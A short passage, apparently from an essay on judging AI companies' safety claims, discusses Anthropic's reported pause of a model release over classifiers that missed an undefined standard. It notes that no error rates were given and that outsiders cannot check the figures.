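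An admission like this is more credible than a boast, because delaying a product usually costs money. But Anthropic had other reasons to make it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community and that its shares rose on the news. Amodei's statement, as quoted, gives no error rates and doesn't define the standard, so outsiders can't tell how far short the classifiers fell. When the releases resume, an assessor should ask which measurements changed and whether anyone outside the company repeated them.
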